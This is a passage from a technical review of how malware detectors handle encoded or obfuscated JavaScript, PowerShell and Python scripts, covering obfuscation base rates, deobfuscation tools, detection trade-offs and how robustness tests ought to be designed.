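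Other experiments with language models cover different transformations or tasks. *Digital Camouflage* (2025) reports tests of three models on code before and after a compiler obfuscated it. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 70% of the bad code before obfuscation and 90% after, but its false positive rate rose from 40% to 70%. All the detection and false positive rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with only 20 examples of each kind, so the exact figures are unreliable.

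Obfuscation does not always reduce performance. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied 19 techniques to programs with security flaws and tested 15 models. Detection often got worse but sometimes improved because the changes removed misleading clues. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 correctly translated 92.9% of plain programs and 90.0% of obfuscated ones into Python. The transformations mainly renamed variables, added unused code or removed formatting, so the text the model needed was still readable.

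None of these experiments includes ROT13 or PowerShell's encoded commands. XOR appears only in the test by Morales and colleagues. Base64 appears in that test and in the JavaScript experiment, where it is one part of data obfuscation. In the JavaScript experiment, its effect can be separated from that of renaming only for detectors that ignore names. No test applies any of the four encodings alone to malicious and harmless scripts and then measures how a learned malware detector's verdicts change.

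## How common obfuscation is in harmless and malicious code

The biased-training experiment showed that detectors can learn to treat obfuscation as a sign of malice. How well this shortcut works outside the laboratory depends on two rates: the share *a* of malicious scripts that are obfuscated, and the share *b* of harmless scripts that are. By Bayes' rule,

odds that an obfuscated script is malicious = odds that any script is malicious × *a*/*b*

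If half of the malicious scripts and half of the harmless ones are obfuscated, the ratio of the two shares, *a*/*b*, is 1, and obfuscation doesn't help distinguish them. If the malicious share *a* is still half but the harmless share *b* is only 0.5%, the ratio is 100. Published values of *b* for websites range from well under 1% to almost 70%, mainly because some researchers count minified code as obfuscated and others don't.

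### Scripts on popular websites

Skolka, Staicu and Pradel (2019), in *Anything to Hide?*, visited the 100,000 most popular websites, of which 85,001 responded, and saved 2.3 million scripts. They discarded duplicates, scripts above 40 kB or below 512 bytes, and files without a function call, which left 424,023. To sort these, they minified or obfuscated scripts with known tools and trained neural networks on the resulting syntax trees.

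The networks labelled 38.5% of the scripts as transformed, meaning minified or obfuscated, but only 0.67% (2,842 scripts) as obfuscated. Nearly all the transformed scripts were therefore minified but not obfuscated.

Most of the obfuscated scripts appear to use whole-script encoding. Of all the scripts, 2,551 (0.6%) resembled the output of DaftLogic Obfuscator, a free online tool that encodes the entire program and runs it through JavaScript's `eval` function. Thousands of scripts on ordinary websites therefore seem to share one stub, as in the identical-tree argument. Some of the scripts may still be harmful, even though the sites are popular. One obfuscated script read a precise clock 336,000 times, which the researchers consider a likely timing attack.

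Five experienced developers checked samples of the labels. The network for transformed code had 13% false negatives, so the true share of transformed code is probably above 38.5%. The check was too small to confirm an obfuscation rate as low as 0.67%, because the developers looked at only 50 scripts that the network had labelled as not obfuscated, and one mistake among them would have implied a true rate above 2%.

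Moog, Demmel and colleagues (2021), in *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild*, found at least one transformed script on 89.4% of the 10,000 most popular websites in September 2020. Of the 46,238 scripts on those websites, 68.2% were minified and 0.4% were obfuscated. The obfuscated share is close to what Skolka and colleagues found, but the share of transformed scripts is nearly twice as high.

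Moog and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the websites they studied were more popular and because they accepted files of up to 2 MB. The size limit probably matters more. Of 120 minified libraries they downloaded, 87 were larger than 40 kB, so the earlier study would have discarded them. Popularity had a smaller effect, since 64.7% of the scripts were transformed even on sites ranked between 90,000 and 100,000.

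The rates were much lower on npm, where 8.5% of 51,053 files from the 10,000 most downloaded packages were minified and 0.25% were obfuscated. Programs usually load these packages from disk, so developers gain little by minifying them. A detector that treats minified code as suspicious would raise far more false alarms on websites than on npm.

These counts are several years old, and newer ones on this scale are hard to find. On the top 2,000 websites, the share of transformed scripts rose steadily between 2015 and 2020, entirely because of minification. *OBsmith* (2025), a paper on testing JavaScript obfuscators, notes that the language's ecosystem and obfuscation tools have changed considerably since the early measurements.

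### Malicious JavaScript

Moog and colleagues applied the same classifiers to three collections of malicious JavaScript from 2015 to 2017. The classifiers labelled as transformed 28.9% of the files from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, 65.9% of a collection of exploit kits, and 73.1% of a public malware collection. At face value, malicious scripts were no more likely to be transformed than scripts on popular websites.

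The true rates for malware are higher because the classifier labelled some transformed files as regular. The researchers inspected 100 malicious files with that label and found that only 25 were regular. Another 57 had randomised names, and 18 passed unreadable strings to `eval`. If the same proportions held in the German collection, between 69% and 81% of its files would be transformed. This estimate is rough because the 100 files came equally from all three collections. Many of the missed files probably belonged to waves like those that defeated JaSt.

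The choice of technique separates malicious from harmless scripts better than transformation in general does. Among transformed scripts, the classifier's average probability for obfuscated names was 25–37% in malware and less than 6.2% in harmless code. For obfuscated strings, the averages were 17–21% and less than 3.3%. These are confidence scores, so they only approximate the share of scripts that use each technique. "String obfuscation" also covers splitting and reversing strings, and the study gives no separate rate for Base64, XOR or ROT13. Still, a detector that distinguishes techniques can use averages that are at least four times as high for malware as for harmless scripts, whereas the ratio for transformation in general is close to one on websites.

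Some malware is not obfuscated. *NOFUS* (Kaplan, Livshits and colleagues, 2011) describes a classifier for obfuscated JavaScript that was deliberately not trained to count minified code as obfuscated. It rated more than 15% of 755 malicious files as not obfuscated, and the researchers confirmed by hand that these contained readable malicious code. But they had captured the files while a browser was running them, typically after the code had decoded several of its own layers. A detector that scans files as they arrive would probably find a smaller share of readable malware.

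Kaplan and colleagues found almost no obfuscation in harmless code. Their classifier scored only three of 7,977 files from the top 50 websites above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that large websites may avoid obfuscation so as not to trigger antivirus products, although the classifier may also have missed some. Such alarms were common at the time. In one crawl of the web, obfuscated JavaScript caused 195 of the 517 alerts from the Norman antivirus engine, and not all of it was malicious. Kaplan and colleagues' classifier also gave high scores to 21 desktop widgets, most or all of them mistakenly. The widgets contained code for encryption or for handling Base64, which a detector can easily misclassify as obfuscation.

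The security company Akamai published a much lower figure for malware. *A New Approach to Blocking Malicious JavaScript* (Black, 2022), a page promoting an Akamai product, reports that at least 25% of the malicious samples used advanced obfuscation and that at least 0.5% of the top 20,000 websites contained obfuscated code. According to ITPro's *A quarter of all malicious JavaScript is obfuscated*, the 25% includes only files that matched one of five packing tools the researchers had profiled. Malware obfuscated in other ways was not counted, so 25% is a minimum. Akamai's Or Katz analyzed more than 30,000 files, according to Dark Reading's *JavaScript Packing Found in More Than 25% of Malicious Sites* (2021).

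| Source | What was counted | Minified or obfuscated | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolka and colleagues | Scripts on the top 100,000 websites | 38.5% | 0.67% |
| Moog and colleagues | Scripts on the top 10,000 websites | 68.6% | 0.40% |
| Moog and colleagues | Files in the top 10,000 npm packages | 8.7% | 0.25% |
| Moog and colleagues | Malicious files, three collections | 29–73% | no separate figure |
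| Kaplan and colleagues | Files from the top 50 websites | no figure | 0.04% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Malicious files | no figure | up to 85% |
| Black | Top 20,000 websites | no figure | at least 0.5% of sites |
| Black | Malicious files | no figure | at least 25% |

Akamai's 25% is about 37 times the 0.67% from Skolka and colleagues, although the two define obfuscation differently. Obfuscation is therefore a useful clue on websites, but a weak basis for a verdict. At these rates, if one script in 1,000 is malicious, fewer than 4% of obfuscated scripts would be malicious.

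### Encoded PowerShell commands

The available figures for PowerShell cover only malware, and the selection of samples distorts them. *PowerDrive* (2019) reports that 94.8% of 4,642 malicious scripts had a single layer of obfuscation. In 89% of those scripts, the layer was an encoding, mostly Base64, so these encoded scripts made up 84% of the total.

But most of the scripts came from the collection behind *Pulling Back the Curtains on EncodedCommand PowerShell Attacks*, a 2017 analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 had searched for samples that used PowerShell's encoded-command option, so nearly all of them were bound to be encoded. The collection supplied about 3,950 working scripts to the later study, close to the 3,918 encoded scripts the study found. The samples were also far from independent, since two generic templates accounted for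 61% of them.

A larger and newer collection does not give a rate either. *PowerPeeler* (2024) gathered 1.7 million PowerShell samples from 2023 to test a de-obfuscation tool. Of these, 492,929 were command lines, but only 381 remained after near-duplicates and invalid samples were removed. Any percentage of the raw files would mostly reflect how often the same few commands recurred. The paper also kept only highly obfuscated script files, because the tool needed them.

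None of these sources measures how often harmless PowerShell is encoded, and without that rate nobody can calculate how much an encoded command should raise suspicion. The answer probably also varies with the management software a company uses. Red Canary's *PowerShell*, a security company's guide based on threats from 2025, and Splunk's rule both warn that flagging commands only because they are encoded may cause many false alarms.

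### Monitoring PyPI for 37 days

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on the stream of new PyPI releases. The detector counts calls to 215 sensitive functions, looks for suspicious sequences of these calls, and measures features such as the entropy of strings and the number of calls to decoding functions. XGBoost then classifies the package from these features. The detector uses signs of obfuscation directly as evidence and does not decode anything.

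Between 31 March and 6 May 2025, the researchers collected 91,949 releases, 216 of which they counted as malicious. They ran the detector at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, and also report what other thresholds would have produced. The last column is calculated from their counts:

| Target false positive rate | Malicious packages caught | Share caught | False alarms | Alerts per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
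| 0.05% | 77 | 35.6% | 35 | 21 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 42.6% | 81 | 33 |
| 1% | 180 | 83.3% | 781 | 182 |
| 10% | 196 | 90.7% | 9,152 | 1,769 |

Reviewers' workload limits the choice of threshold. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and abandoned it two years later because of false positives. Its maintainers have about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, and each alert takes about a minute. Montaruli and colleagues estimate that reviewing the false alarms at the 0.1% setting would take 15 minutes a week. Reviewing the correct alerts too would bring the total to about 33 minutes. Catching 83% of the malware would take about three hours a week.

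The same threshold can create a different workload on another set of packages. The researchers also used the detector at the 10% setting to monitor 1,596 releases of packages that a large software company used, and it flagged 46 (2.9%). None of these packages was attacked during the test, so the test could not measure a detection rate.

Field results were also worse than laboratory results. At a false positive rate of 1%, an earlier version of the detector found 95% of the malware in a standard test set, but only 68% in an 80-day run on PyPI in late 2024. The researchers conclude that existing datasets may not represent the packages on PyPI.

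They then searched the 92 packages caught in the 37-day run for obfuscation:

| Technique | Packages |
|---|---|
| Base64 or a related encoding | 40 |
| Hexadecimal encoding | 6 |
| Strings split and reordered | 2 |
| Strings stored as lists of byte values | 1 |
| Disguised function names | 1 |

The rows overlap because all 40 obfuscated packages used Base64 or a related encoding. The other 52 packages, more than half of the total, used none of these techniques. The detector also searches for XOR, but the published breakdown doesn't list it. The results don't distinguish string-level from whole-script encoding.

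The 43% rate applies only to the packages the detector caught. The detector uses signs of obfuscation as evidence, so it may catch obfuscated malware more easily than plain malware, which would make the rate too high. The researchers do not report how many of the 124 missed packages were obfuscated, so the share among all 216 could be anywhere from 19% to 76%.

In the 80-day run, two versions of the detector found 254 malicious packages, of which 66 (26%) were obfuscated. The increase to 43% in the later run does not necessarily mean that attackers had changed their methods, because that run used a stricter threshold and a few attackers can shift the rate by uploading many similar packages. In the 37-day run, 87 of the 92 detected packages belonged to 22 campaigns. The study gives no obfuscation rate for harmless packages, so the ratio *a*/*b* for PyPI remains unknown.

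In the laboratory, training on obfuscated malware raised the detection rate for malware altered to mislead the detector from 24% to 87%. In the 80-day run on PyPI, the retrained detector found 65 obfuscated packages, compared with 59 for the original, but two fewer plain ones. The benefit was small because most of the malware in the run was not obfuscated in these ways.

The count of missed malware is a minimum because the researchers took their labels only from public lists of malicious packages and their own review of the detector's alerts. If both sources had missed another 100 malicious packages, the share caught would be 29% instead of 42.6%. Both are especially likely to miss well-encoded malware, which these results would then count as harmless.

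## What detectors gain and lose by decoding or running the script first

A defender can recover the original text of an encoded script before classifying it. In an experiment reported in *PowerPeeler*, researchers searched 381 obfuscated PowerShell command lines for web addresses, IP addresses, file paths and registry keys (entries in Windows' settings database), and found 26. After their tool decoded the commands, the same search found 433. A detector that does not decode would miss nearly all of that evidence. In longer script files, where more of the text was readable to begin with, the count rose less steeply, from 11,657 to 15,834.

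### How tools recover the hidden text

The line `print(decode("aGVsbG8="))` contains everything needed to decode its text. A tool can find the part of the syntax tree (the subtree) that does the decoding, run only `decode("aGVsbG8=")` in an isolated session, and replace it with the result, "hello". If the result is itself code, the tool parses it and searches again, so it can work through several layers. Choosing the right subtree is difficult because the tool recovers only a fragment if it picks too small a subtree, and runs the script instead of just decoding it if it picks too large a one.

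Another approach leaves the decoding to the interpreter, which needs plain code to run. Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface lets PowerShell pass the decoded code to an antivirus product just before running it, so the product does not need to recognise the encoding. However, the decoded code is available only after the script starts, which is too late for a service that checks files before anyone uses them.

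A defender can also run the whole script in a sandbox, but this reveals only the branches that execute. If a script prints "hello" on Mondays and "goodbye" on other days, a test on a Tuesday will not show "hello". Forced execution makes the interpreter follow both branches, which reveals more code but can also put the program into states that would never occur in normal use.

### Detection before and after recovery

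In *Effective and Light-Weight Deobfuscation and Semantic-Aware Attack Detection for PowerShell Scripts*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) describe a tool they built to recover obfuscated subtrees of a script's syntax tree. A simple classifier uses 76 features, including entropy, token lengths and the number of nodes of each type, to decide which subtrees are obfuscated. The researchers note that an encoded script has only about ten nodes, however many the original had, which fits the argument that different scripts have identical trees once encoded.

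They collected 2,342 harmless and 4,141 malicious scripts, but used only 75 of the malicious ones to compare detection before and after recovery. They obfuscated each of these 75 in four ways and submitted every version to Microsoft Defender and VirusTotal. A script counted as detected on VirusTotal if at least one product flagged it.

| Version of the 75 scripts | Defender, before recovery | Defender, after | VirusTotal, before recovery | VirusTotal, after |
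|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Individual names and strings disguised | 0% | 48.0% | 0% | 76.0% |
| Whole script rearranged as a string | 1.3% | 78.6% | 8.0% | 90.6% |
| Whole script encoded with a key | 0% | 84.0% | 2.6% | 96.0% |
| Whole script in hexadecimal | 0% | 89.3% | 0% | 97.3% |

Recovery helped most with whole-script encoding, which hides the most from a detector that does not decode. Decoding the block restores the whole original program. When the obfuscation affects many small parts of a script, the tool has to find and repair each one.

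Li and colleagues excluded three VirusTotal products from these counts because they flagged scripts for being obfuscated, even harmless ones, so some commercial products evidently use this shortcut too. The remaining products raised no false alarms on 75 harmless scripts or their obfuscated versions, but that sample is small. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless scripts would still have about a 10% chance of flagging none of the 75.

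The researchers also rebuilt two learned detectors and trained them on scripts they had not obfuscated. One, based on the syntax-tree design by Rusak and colleagues, found none of the obfuscated malware before recovery and 90.7% after it. The other, which uses individual characters, found 12.1% before and 95.7% after.

This is the most direct evidence that decoding helps a learned detector, but it probably overstates the benefit. Neither detector had been trained on the four kinds of obfuscation, and the JavaScript experiments by Ren and colleagues show that such training can restore much of the lost accuracy. SCORE, which was over 98% accurate on scripts labelled as Base64, was probably trained on thousands of similar scripts. Li and colleagues also don't report false positive rates for the two rebuilt detectors.

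Decoding leaves a detector's other weaknesses in place. When the researchers further altered malicious scripts without changing what the scripts did, the syntax-tree detector found only 9.6% of them. Their own detector, which looks for sets of commands that often occur together in attacks, still found 92.3%.

### Scripts as PowerShell receives them

Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2019), in *AMSI-Based Detection of Malicious PowerShell Code Using Contextual Embeddings*, trained detectors on text from Microsoft's scan interface. They compared the interface with logs of PowerShell command lines at a large antivirus company. In one week, the interface recorded 374 million events and the logs recorded 177 million. The word "function" appeared in 39% of the interface's events but only 0.14% of the logged commands. The logs mostly contain the commands that launch scripts, while the interface also supplies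 the scripts themselves.

Hendler and colleagues' best detector takes both tokens and individual characters as input. It found 89.4% of 1,329 malicious samples at a false positive rate of no more than 0.1%. SCORE's 98.1% is higher, but Hendler and colleagues used a harder test. They removed near-duplicates, trained the detector on code from May to July 2018, and tested it on code from the following three months. On held-out code from the training period, it found 92.9% of malicious samples.

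The interface passes on the code that is about to run but not the result of every expression inside it, so some names can remain obfuscated. A character-based detector caught 29 malicious samples that a token-based one missed, which the researchers attribute to this remaining obfuscation. Even a detector that receives decoded text therefore benefits from some resistance to obfuscation.

Hendler and colleagues did not test the same detector without the interface, so their results do not show how much the decoded text improved detection. The malicious code came from a sandbox and the harmless code from employees' computers, so the detector may also have learned some differences between the two environments. The detector has still been useful in practice. The company began using it in April 2019, and over the next three months it processed more than 3 billion events, and on average more than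 80% of its alerts were correct.

### How often recovery succeeds

PowerPeeler runs a script in a modified version of PowerShell, records the result of each expression, and writes the results back into the script. To test it, the researchers obfuscated 100 scripts two or three times each and checked the recovered versions by hand. PowerPeeler recovered 95 correctly, compared with 46 for the next best tool, 17 for the language model GPT-4, and 15 for the tool by Li and colleagues.

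Two things may explain why Li and colleagues found large gains in detection despite that last figure. Most of their own test scripts had only one layer of obfuscation, which made recovery easier. A few recovered commands may also be enough for a detector to identify a script as malicious, so it does not need a perfect copy.

Real files were harder for PowerPeeler. With a two-minute limit per file, it produced valid code for 3,421 of 4,264 obfuscated script files, or 80%. When the researchers ran the recovered scripts, 97.1% made the same sequence of important system calls as the originals, so by this standard the tool recovered about 78% of all the files. The tool cannot recover code in branches that do not run, and the researchers left out scripts that need a key from elsewhere.

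PowerPeeler was also tested with Microsoft Defender on ten obfuscated versions of one known malicious script. Defender let all ten run in ordinary PowerShell but blocked all ten when PowerPeeler supplied the deobfuscated text. Better decoding can therefore help an existing product, but one script is little evidence of how often it would.

*CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for JavaScript that Google uses to help detect malicious code. It deals only with strings hidden by Obfuscator.IO, which the researchers say is the obfuscator malware developers use most. The language model Gemini finds the functions that store and decode the strings. Conventional software then runs those functions in a sandbox and puts the plain strings back into the script.

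The researchers did not use Gemini to decode the strings because a single wrong calculation can change what a program does. When they used one version of the model to simplify a program that printed "world hello", it returned "hello world", even though its written reasoning had the correct order.

The researchers tested CASCADE on about 11,700 obfuscated files. Gemini gave an answer for 99.3% of them, and 99.6% of its answers were correct. The string recovery step succeeded on 98.9% of the files, meaning only that the program finished within a minute without crashing, and it restored an average of 945 pieces of text in each. All the test files came from the obfuscator that CASCADE was designed for, and the researchers do not report whether the recovered strings improved malware detection.

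*From Obfuscated to Obvious* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) presents JSimplifier, a tool designed to cover many more kinds of JavaScript obfuscation. It analyses the syntax tree, runs selected pieces of code in a sandbox, and uses a language model to give variables meaningful names. In a test with one short program and 20 obfuscation techniques, the syntax-tree analysis handled 14. Running code in the sandbox raised this to 19, and the language model handled the last one, variable renaming.

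JSimplifier processed all 44,421 files in a larger collection, including 23,212 malicious ones. The researchers also report 100% correctness on a sample of 400 files, but they counted any valid JavaScript output as correct. Of 100 recovered programs they checked, 83 still behaved like the originals. They attribute most of the failures to the language model's renaming, which sometimes left a program referring to variables that no longer existed. Renaming is meant to help human analysts, so an automatic detector could do without it.

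JSimplifier also simplified real malware much less than artificial test files. It cut program length by 88% on a benchmark of files with several layers of obfuscation, but by only 5.7% on 1,000 real malicious files. Zhou and colleagues, who measured length by counting operators and the values they act on, attribute the difference to the complexity of real code. Some of the real files may also have contained less removable code.

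*PyFEX* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies forced execution to Python. It uses a modified version of the standard Python interpreter that follows both sides of each condition. If an operation fails, for example because a server no longer responds, PyFEX supplies a placeholder object and continues. It also calls functions that the program never used during the test. Because it works inside the interpreter, it can analyse compiled Python files, which a source-code parser cannot read.

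The researchers combined PyFEX with a language model and monitored new packages on PyPI for 90 days. They found 212 previously unreported malicious packages, which had been downloaded more than 91,000 times in total. The method finds real threats, but the share it finds can't be calculated because the total number of malicious packages in that period is unknown.

### Time per script

The published times come from different computers and from files of different sizes, so only the large differences between them mean much. The last column shows how long a million items would take one after another:

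| System | What the time covers | Average per item | One million items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCORE | Classification without decoding | 45 ms | 12.5 hours |
| Hendler and colleagues | Classification of text from the scan interface | 4 ms | 1.1 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Recovery | 0.46 s | 5 days |
| Jiang and colleagues | String recovery | 2.3 s | 27 days |
| Zhou and colleagues | Recovery without the language model | 9.2 s | 107 days |
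| Zhou and colleagues | Recovery with the language model | 87.3 s | 2.8 years |

The time for CASCADE probably excludes the query to Gemini. The times for JSimplifier come from 1,000 files averaging 82 kB. On the full malicious collection, which averaged 392 kB per file, JSimplifier took 83 seconds per file, apparently without the language model. PowerPeeler processes script files at a reported 14,887 bytes per second, so an average file in its test set (524 kB) would take roughly 35 seconds.

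Neither SCORE nor the detector by Hendler and colleagues does any decoding, although the latter receives text that PowerShell has already decoded. The other tools' recovery time adds to the classification time, and even the fastest tool takes about ten times as long as SCORE takes to classify a script.

### Arguments for and against decoding

Speed is the clearest advantage of not decoding, but a defender does not have to decode every script. If a fast detector takes *c* seconds and sends a share *q* of scripts to a recovery tool that takes *t* seconds, the average time per script is

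*c* + *q* × *t*

Skolka and colleagues labelled 0.67% of scripts on popular websites as obfuscated. If SCORE's 45 milliseconds applied to every script and only that share went to JSimplifier without its language model, the average would be 0.045 + 0.0067 × 9.2, or about 0.11 seconds per script. Google similarly uses a YARA rule to select files for CASCADE. Encoding then prompts closer inspection rather than an alarm, so a harmless encoded script takes some extra computing time but does not automatically become a false positive. This approach would save less time in a company where many routine PowerShell commands are encoded.

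Detectors that only read text are also safer, because recovery tools usually run at least part of an untrusted script. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that code could theoretically escape their sandbox, and recommend further isolation for everyday use. PowerPeeler blocks downloads and certain commands that would shut down the test machine. These precautions reduce the risk but make such a system more work to run.

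A detector that depends on recovery also inherits its failures. The developers of AST2Vec avoided de-obfuscation for this reason, and PowerPeeler's failure to produce valid code for a fifth of real files supports their concern. If recovery works for a share *r* of obfuscated malware, and the detector finds a share *d* of the recovered scripts and *u* of the others, its overall true positive rate is

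*r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *u*

PowerPeeler had a 78% recovery rate, and Li and colleagues' syntax-tree detector had a 90.7% detection rate after recovery. If the two were combined, the overall detection rate would be 71%, assuming the detector missed every script that recovery failed on, as it did in Li and colleagues' test. If the detector had also trained on undecoded scripts and found half of the scripts that could not be recovered, the overall rate would be 82%. Learning from undecoded text is therefore useful even for a defender who decodes whenever possible.

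The main argument for decoding is that some errors can only be corrected that way. Decoding gives the detector the commands and addresses that distinguish a malicious script from a harmless one with the same stub. If the key is not in the file, the scan interface can still supply the code after the script obtains the key and decodes itself on the user's computer.

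## What a test of obfuscation robustness should measure

Malware detectors often look better in research papers than they are, because of mistakes in how researchers choose data and report results. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten such mistakes and found at least three in every paper. The most common were unrepresentative data, which affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and training on information that would not be available in practice, which affected 73%. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) made a similar list of nine problems for language models and found at least one in each of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024. Those papers mentioned only 15.7% of the problems found in them.

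Neither review is about encoded scripts, but many of the same mistakes can make a detector seem more resistant to obfuscation than it is.

### Checking labels and transformed scripts

A test must first establish which transformation each script contains. Arp and colleagues recommend checking labels by hand, at least on a random sample. Such a check would probably have exposed the problem with SCORE's ROT13 label, which covered 92.5% of the test set. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the transformations themselves, because existing tools could not determine with certainty how a script had been obfuscated. The label should also record whether the encoding covers single strings or the whole script.

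Labels for malice need similar care, because antivirus products are more likely to disagree about obfuscated scripts, and researchers sometimes leave out files on which products disagree. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) left out Android apps that only one to three products had flagged, about 13% of the collection it drew on, on the grounds that counting them as either harmless or malicious could put some detectors at a disadvantage. Arp and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later warned against removing uncertain files from test data. Removing them from a test of obfuscation would probably make the test too easy.

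A transformed script must also still work. If encoding breaks a malicious script, a detector that passes it has arguably made no mistake, but the test counts a miss. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, define equivalence through a suite of tests. An original program *z* and its transformed version *z*′ count as equivalent if

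⟦*z*⟧^τ = ⟦*z*′⟧^τ for every test τ in the suite,

where ⟦*z*⟧^τ is what the program does during test τ. For `print("hello")`, a test could run both versions and compare their output. If the script printed "goodbye" on some days, the suite would need a test for each case. Equivalence in this sense is therefore only as reliable as the suite.

Montaruli and colleagues checked their Python transformations with unit tests, which automatically check individual functions, and on some real malicious packages. Ren and colleagues describe no such check. They used popular tools, so widespread breakage is unlikely, but some of the malware that detectors missed may no longer have worked. Pierazzi and colleagues set further requirements for altered programs. *DroidBreaker* (2026) disputes two of them, plausibility to a human reader and resistance to simple clean-up, but keeps the requirement to preserve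 behaviour.

Transformations can also fail. None of the six in the JavaScript experiment worked on every file, and the researchers kept only the files on which all six worked. The results may not apply to the excluded files, so a test should report how many harmless and how many malicious files it excluded for this reason.

### Matched pairs and separate error rates

Matched pairs isolate the effect of one transformation, but they should include benign samples as well as malware. A test with only malware pairs would have missed CodeBERT's many false alarms in the JavaScript experiment.

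With pairs, researchers can also count how many verdicts change. Suppose a detector catches 90 of 100 malicious scripts before encoding and 90 afterwards. It may have caught the same 90 both times, or it may have missed ten of those after encoding and caught the ten it had missed before. In the second case, encoding changed a fifth of the verdicts although the overall rate stayed the same. Ren and colleagues report only overall rates, so their results don't show how many verdicts changed.

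The detector and its threshold should stay the same for both versions of a script. Arp and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold on the test data makes results look too good, and recommend choosing it on a separate validation set. Montaruli and colleagues instead chose target false positive rates to suit the people who would review the alerts.

Keeping the detector fixed is harder with commercial language models, because their developers update them under the same name. Evertz and colleagues ran one method for detecting hate speech on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 family. It found 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. If researchers tested plain scripts on one version and encoded scripts on another, they could mistake such a difference for an effect of encoding. Yet 73.6% of the papers in the review did not identify the models precisely enough for others to repeat the work.

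A test should report counts and confidence intervals with its false negative and false positive rates. If a detector makes no errors on *n* independent scripts, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 malicious scripts with no misses, and showing a false positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless scripts with no false alarms. SCORE's five XOR scripts are far too few for either. Near-copies of the same script are not independent, so a test set that contains them needs to be larger.

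### How 1% of scripts can cause most false alarms

JaSt's results show how much a single accuracy figure can hide. In the JavaScript experiment, JaSt flagged 0.2% of harmless files in their original form and 34.5% after data obfuscation. Suppose a company scans a million harmless scripts, and 1% of them have this kind of obfuscation:

| Harmless scripts | Number | False positive rate | False alarms | Accuracy |
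|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 990,000 | 0.2% | 1,980 | 99.8% |
| Obfuscated | 10,000 | 34.5% | 3,450 | 65.5% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.54% | 5,430 | 99.46% |

The obfuscated scripts are 1% of the total but cause about 64% of the false alarms. Overall accuracy is still 99.46%, only a third of a percentage point lower than on plain scripts. If all the scripts were plain, the company would have 2,000 false alarms to review instead of 5,430.

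In general, if a share *q* of harmless scripts is obfuscated, and the false positive rates are *r* for plain scripts and *s* for obfuscated ones, the obfuscated scripts' share of false alarms is

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*r*)

For JaSt, obfuscated scripts cause more than half of the false alarms once *q* is above about 0.6%. The assumed 1% is higher than the 0.4–0.67% that researchers measured on popular websites, but even at 0.67%, obfuscated scripts would cause 54% of the false alarms.

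These shares are uncertain because JaSt made so few errors on the original files. Its 0.2% error rate comes from five of the 2,500 harmless test files, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07% to 0.47%. Across that range, the obfuscated scripts' share of false alarms in the table would vary from 43% to 84%. The calculation also assumes that obfuscation in a company's scripts affects JaSt as the researchers' tools did. The company could replace these assumptions with its own figures by recording which of its false alarms involve obfuscated scripts.

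### Obfuscated harmless scripts and plain malware

Obfuscated harmless scripts and unobfuscated malware are the best test of whether a detector relies on obfuscation. An ordinary test set may contain few of either, so researchers have to add more or report results for them separately.

Ren and colleagues deliberately biased the training, then used such files to expose this shortcut. A similar test of an ordinarily trained detector would show how far it has learned the same shortcut. Researchers should compare the groups using scripts with similar purposes and lengths, since plain and obfuscated malware may come from different attacks.

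Obfuscation can sometimes be reasonable evidence. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation that is misleading in one setting can be a valid signal in another, and recommend defining a detector's objective in advance. PyPI's maintainers might reasonably want to inspect any new package that hides its code. The cross test matters when developers claim that their detector recognises malicious behaviour.

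Tests can also find shortcuts by comparing programs that look alike but deserve different verdicts. Evertz and colleagues cite research in which language models scored highly on tests for security flaws but could not tell flawed functions from their repaired versions. The models still scored highly after the researchers removed the code's structure, so the models must have relied on other features. Harmless and malicious scripts with the same decoder stub would pose a similar problem for a malware detector.

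### Leaving tools, sources and families out of training

A detector may do well on Base64 because it trained on scripts from the same encoding tool. To test whether it can handle unfamiliar obfuscation, researchers have to use scripts from tools left out of training. The JavaScript detectors lost most of the benefit of retraining when Ren and colleagues switched to another transformation.

*Automatic Identification of Obfuscated JavaScript using Machine Learning* (Lima, 2021) describes a similar test of a classifier that identifies obfuscated code, whether harmless or malicious. Lima trained it on about 100,000 regular files and 170,000 obfuscated ones, and it reached an F1 of 99.99% on obfuscation tools included in the training data. When Lima removed one tool at a time from that data, the classifier still recognised the output of some missing tools but not of others. An average over several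 missing tools can hide this, so a test should report the result for each one. Lima also concluded that a varied training set matters more than a large one.

Lima left out sources of code as well, because a classifier can learn where files come from. Arp and colleagues showed this with DREBIN, an Android malware detector. They trained and tested it on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores, then replaced the malicious apps with malware from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the true positive rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. One of the five strongest signs of a harmless app was the web address play.google.com. SCORE could have learned similar clues, because its harmless and malicious scripts came from different sources.

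Researchers should leave whole malware families out of training too, because SCORE missed a much larger share of scripts from small families than from large ones.

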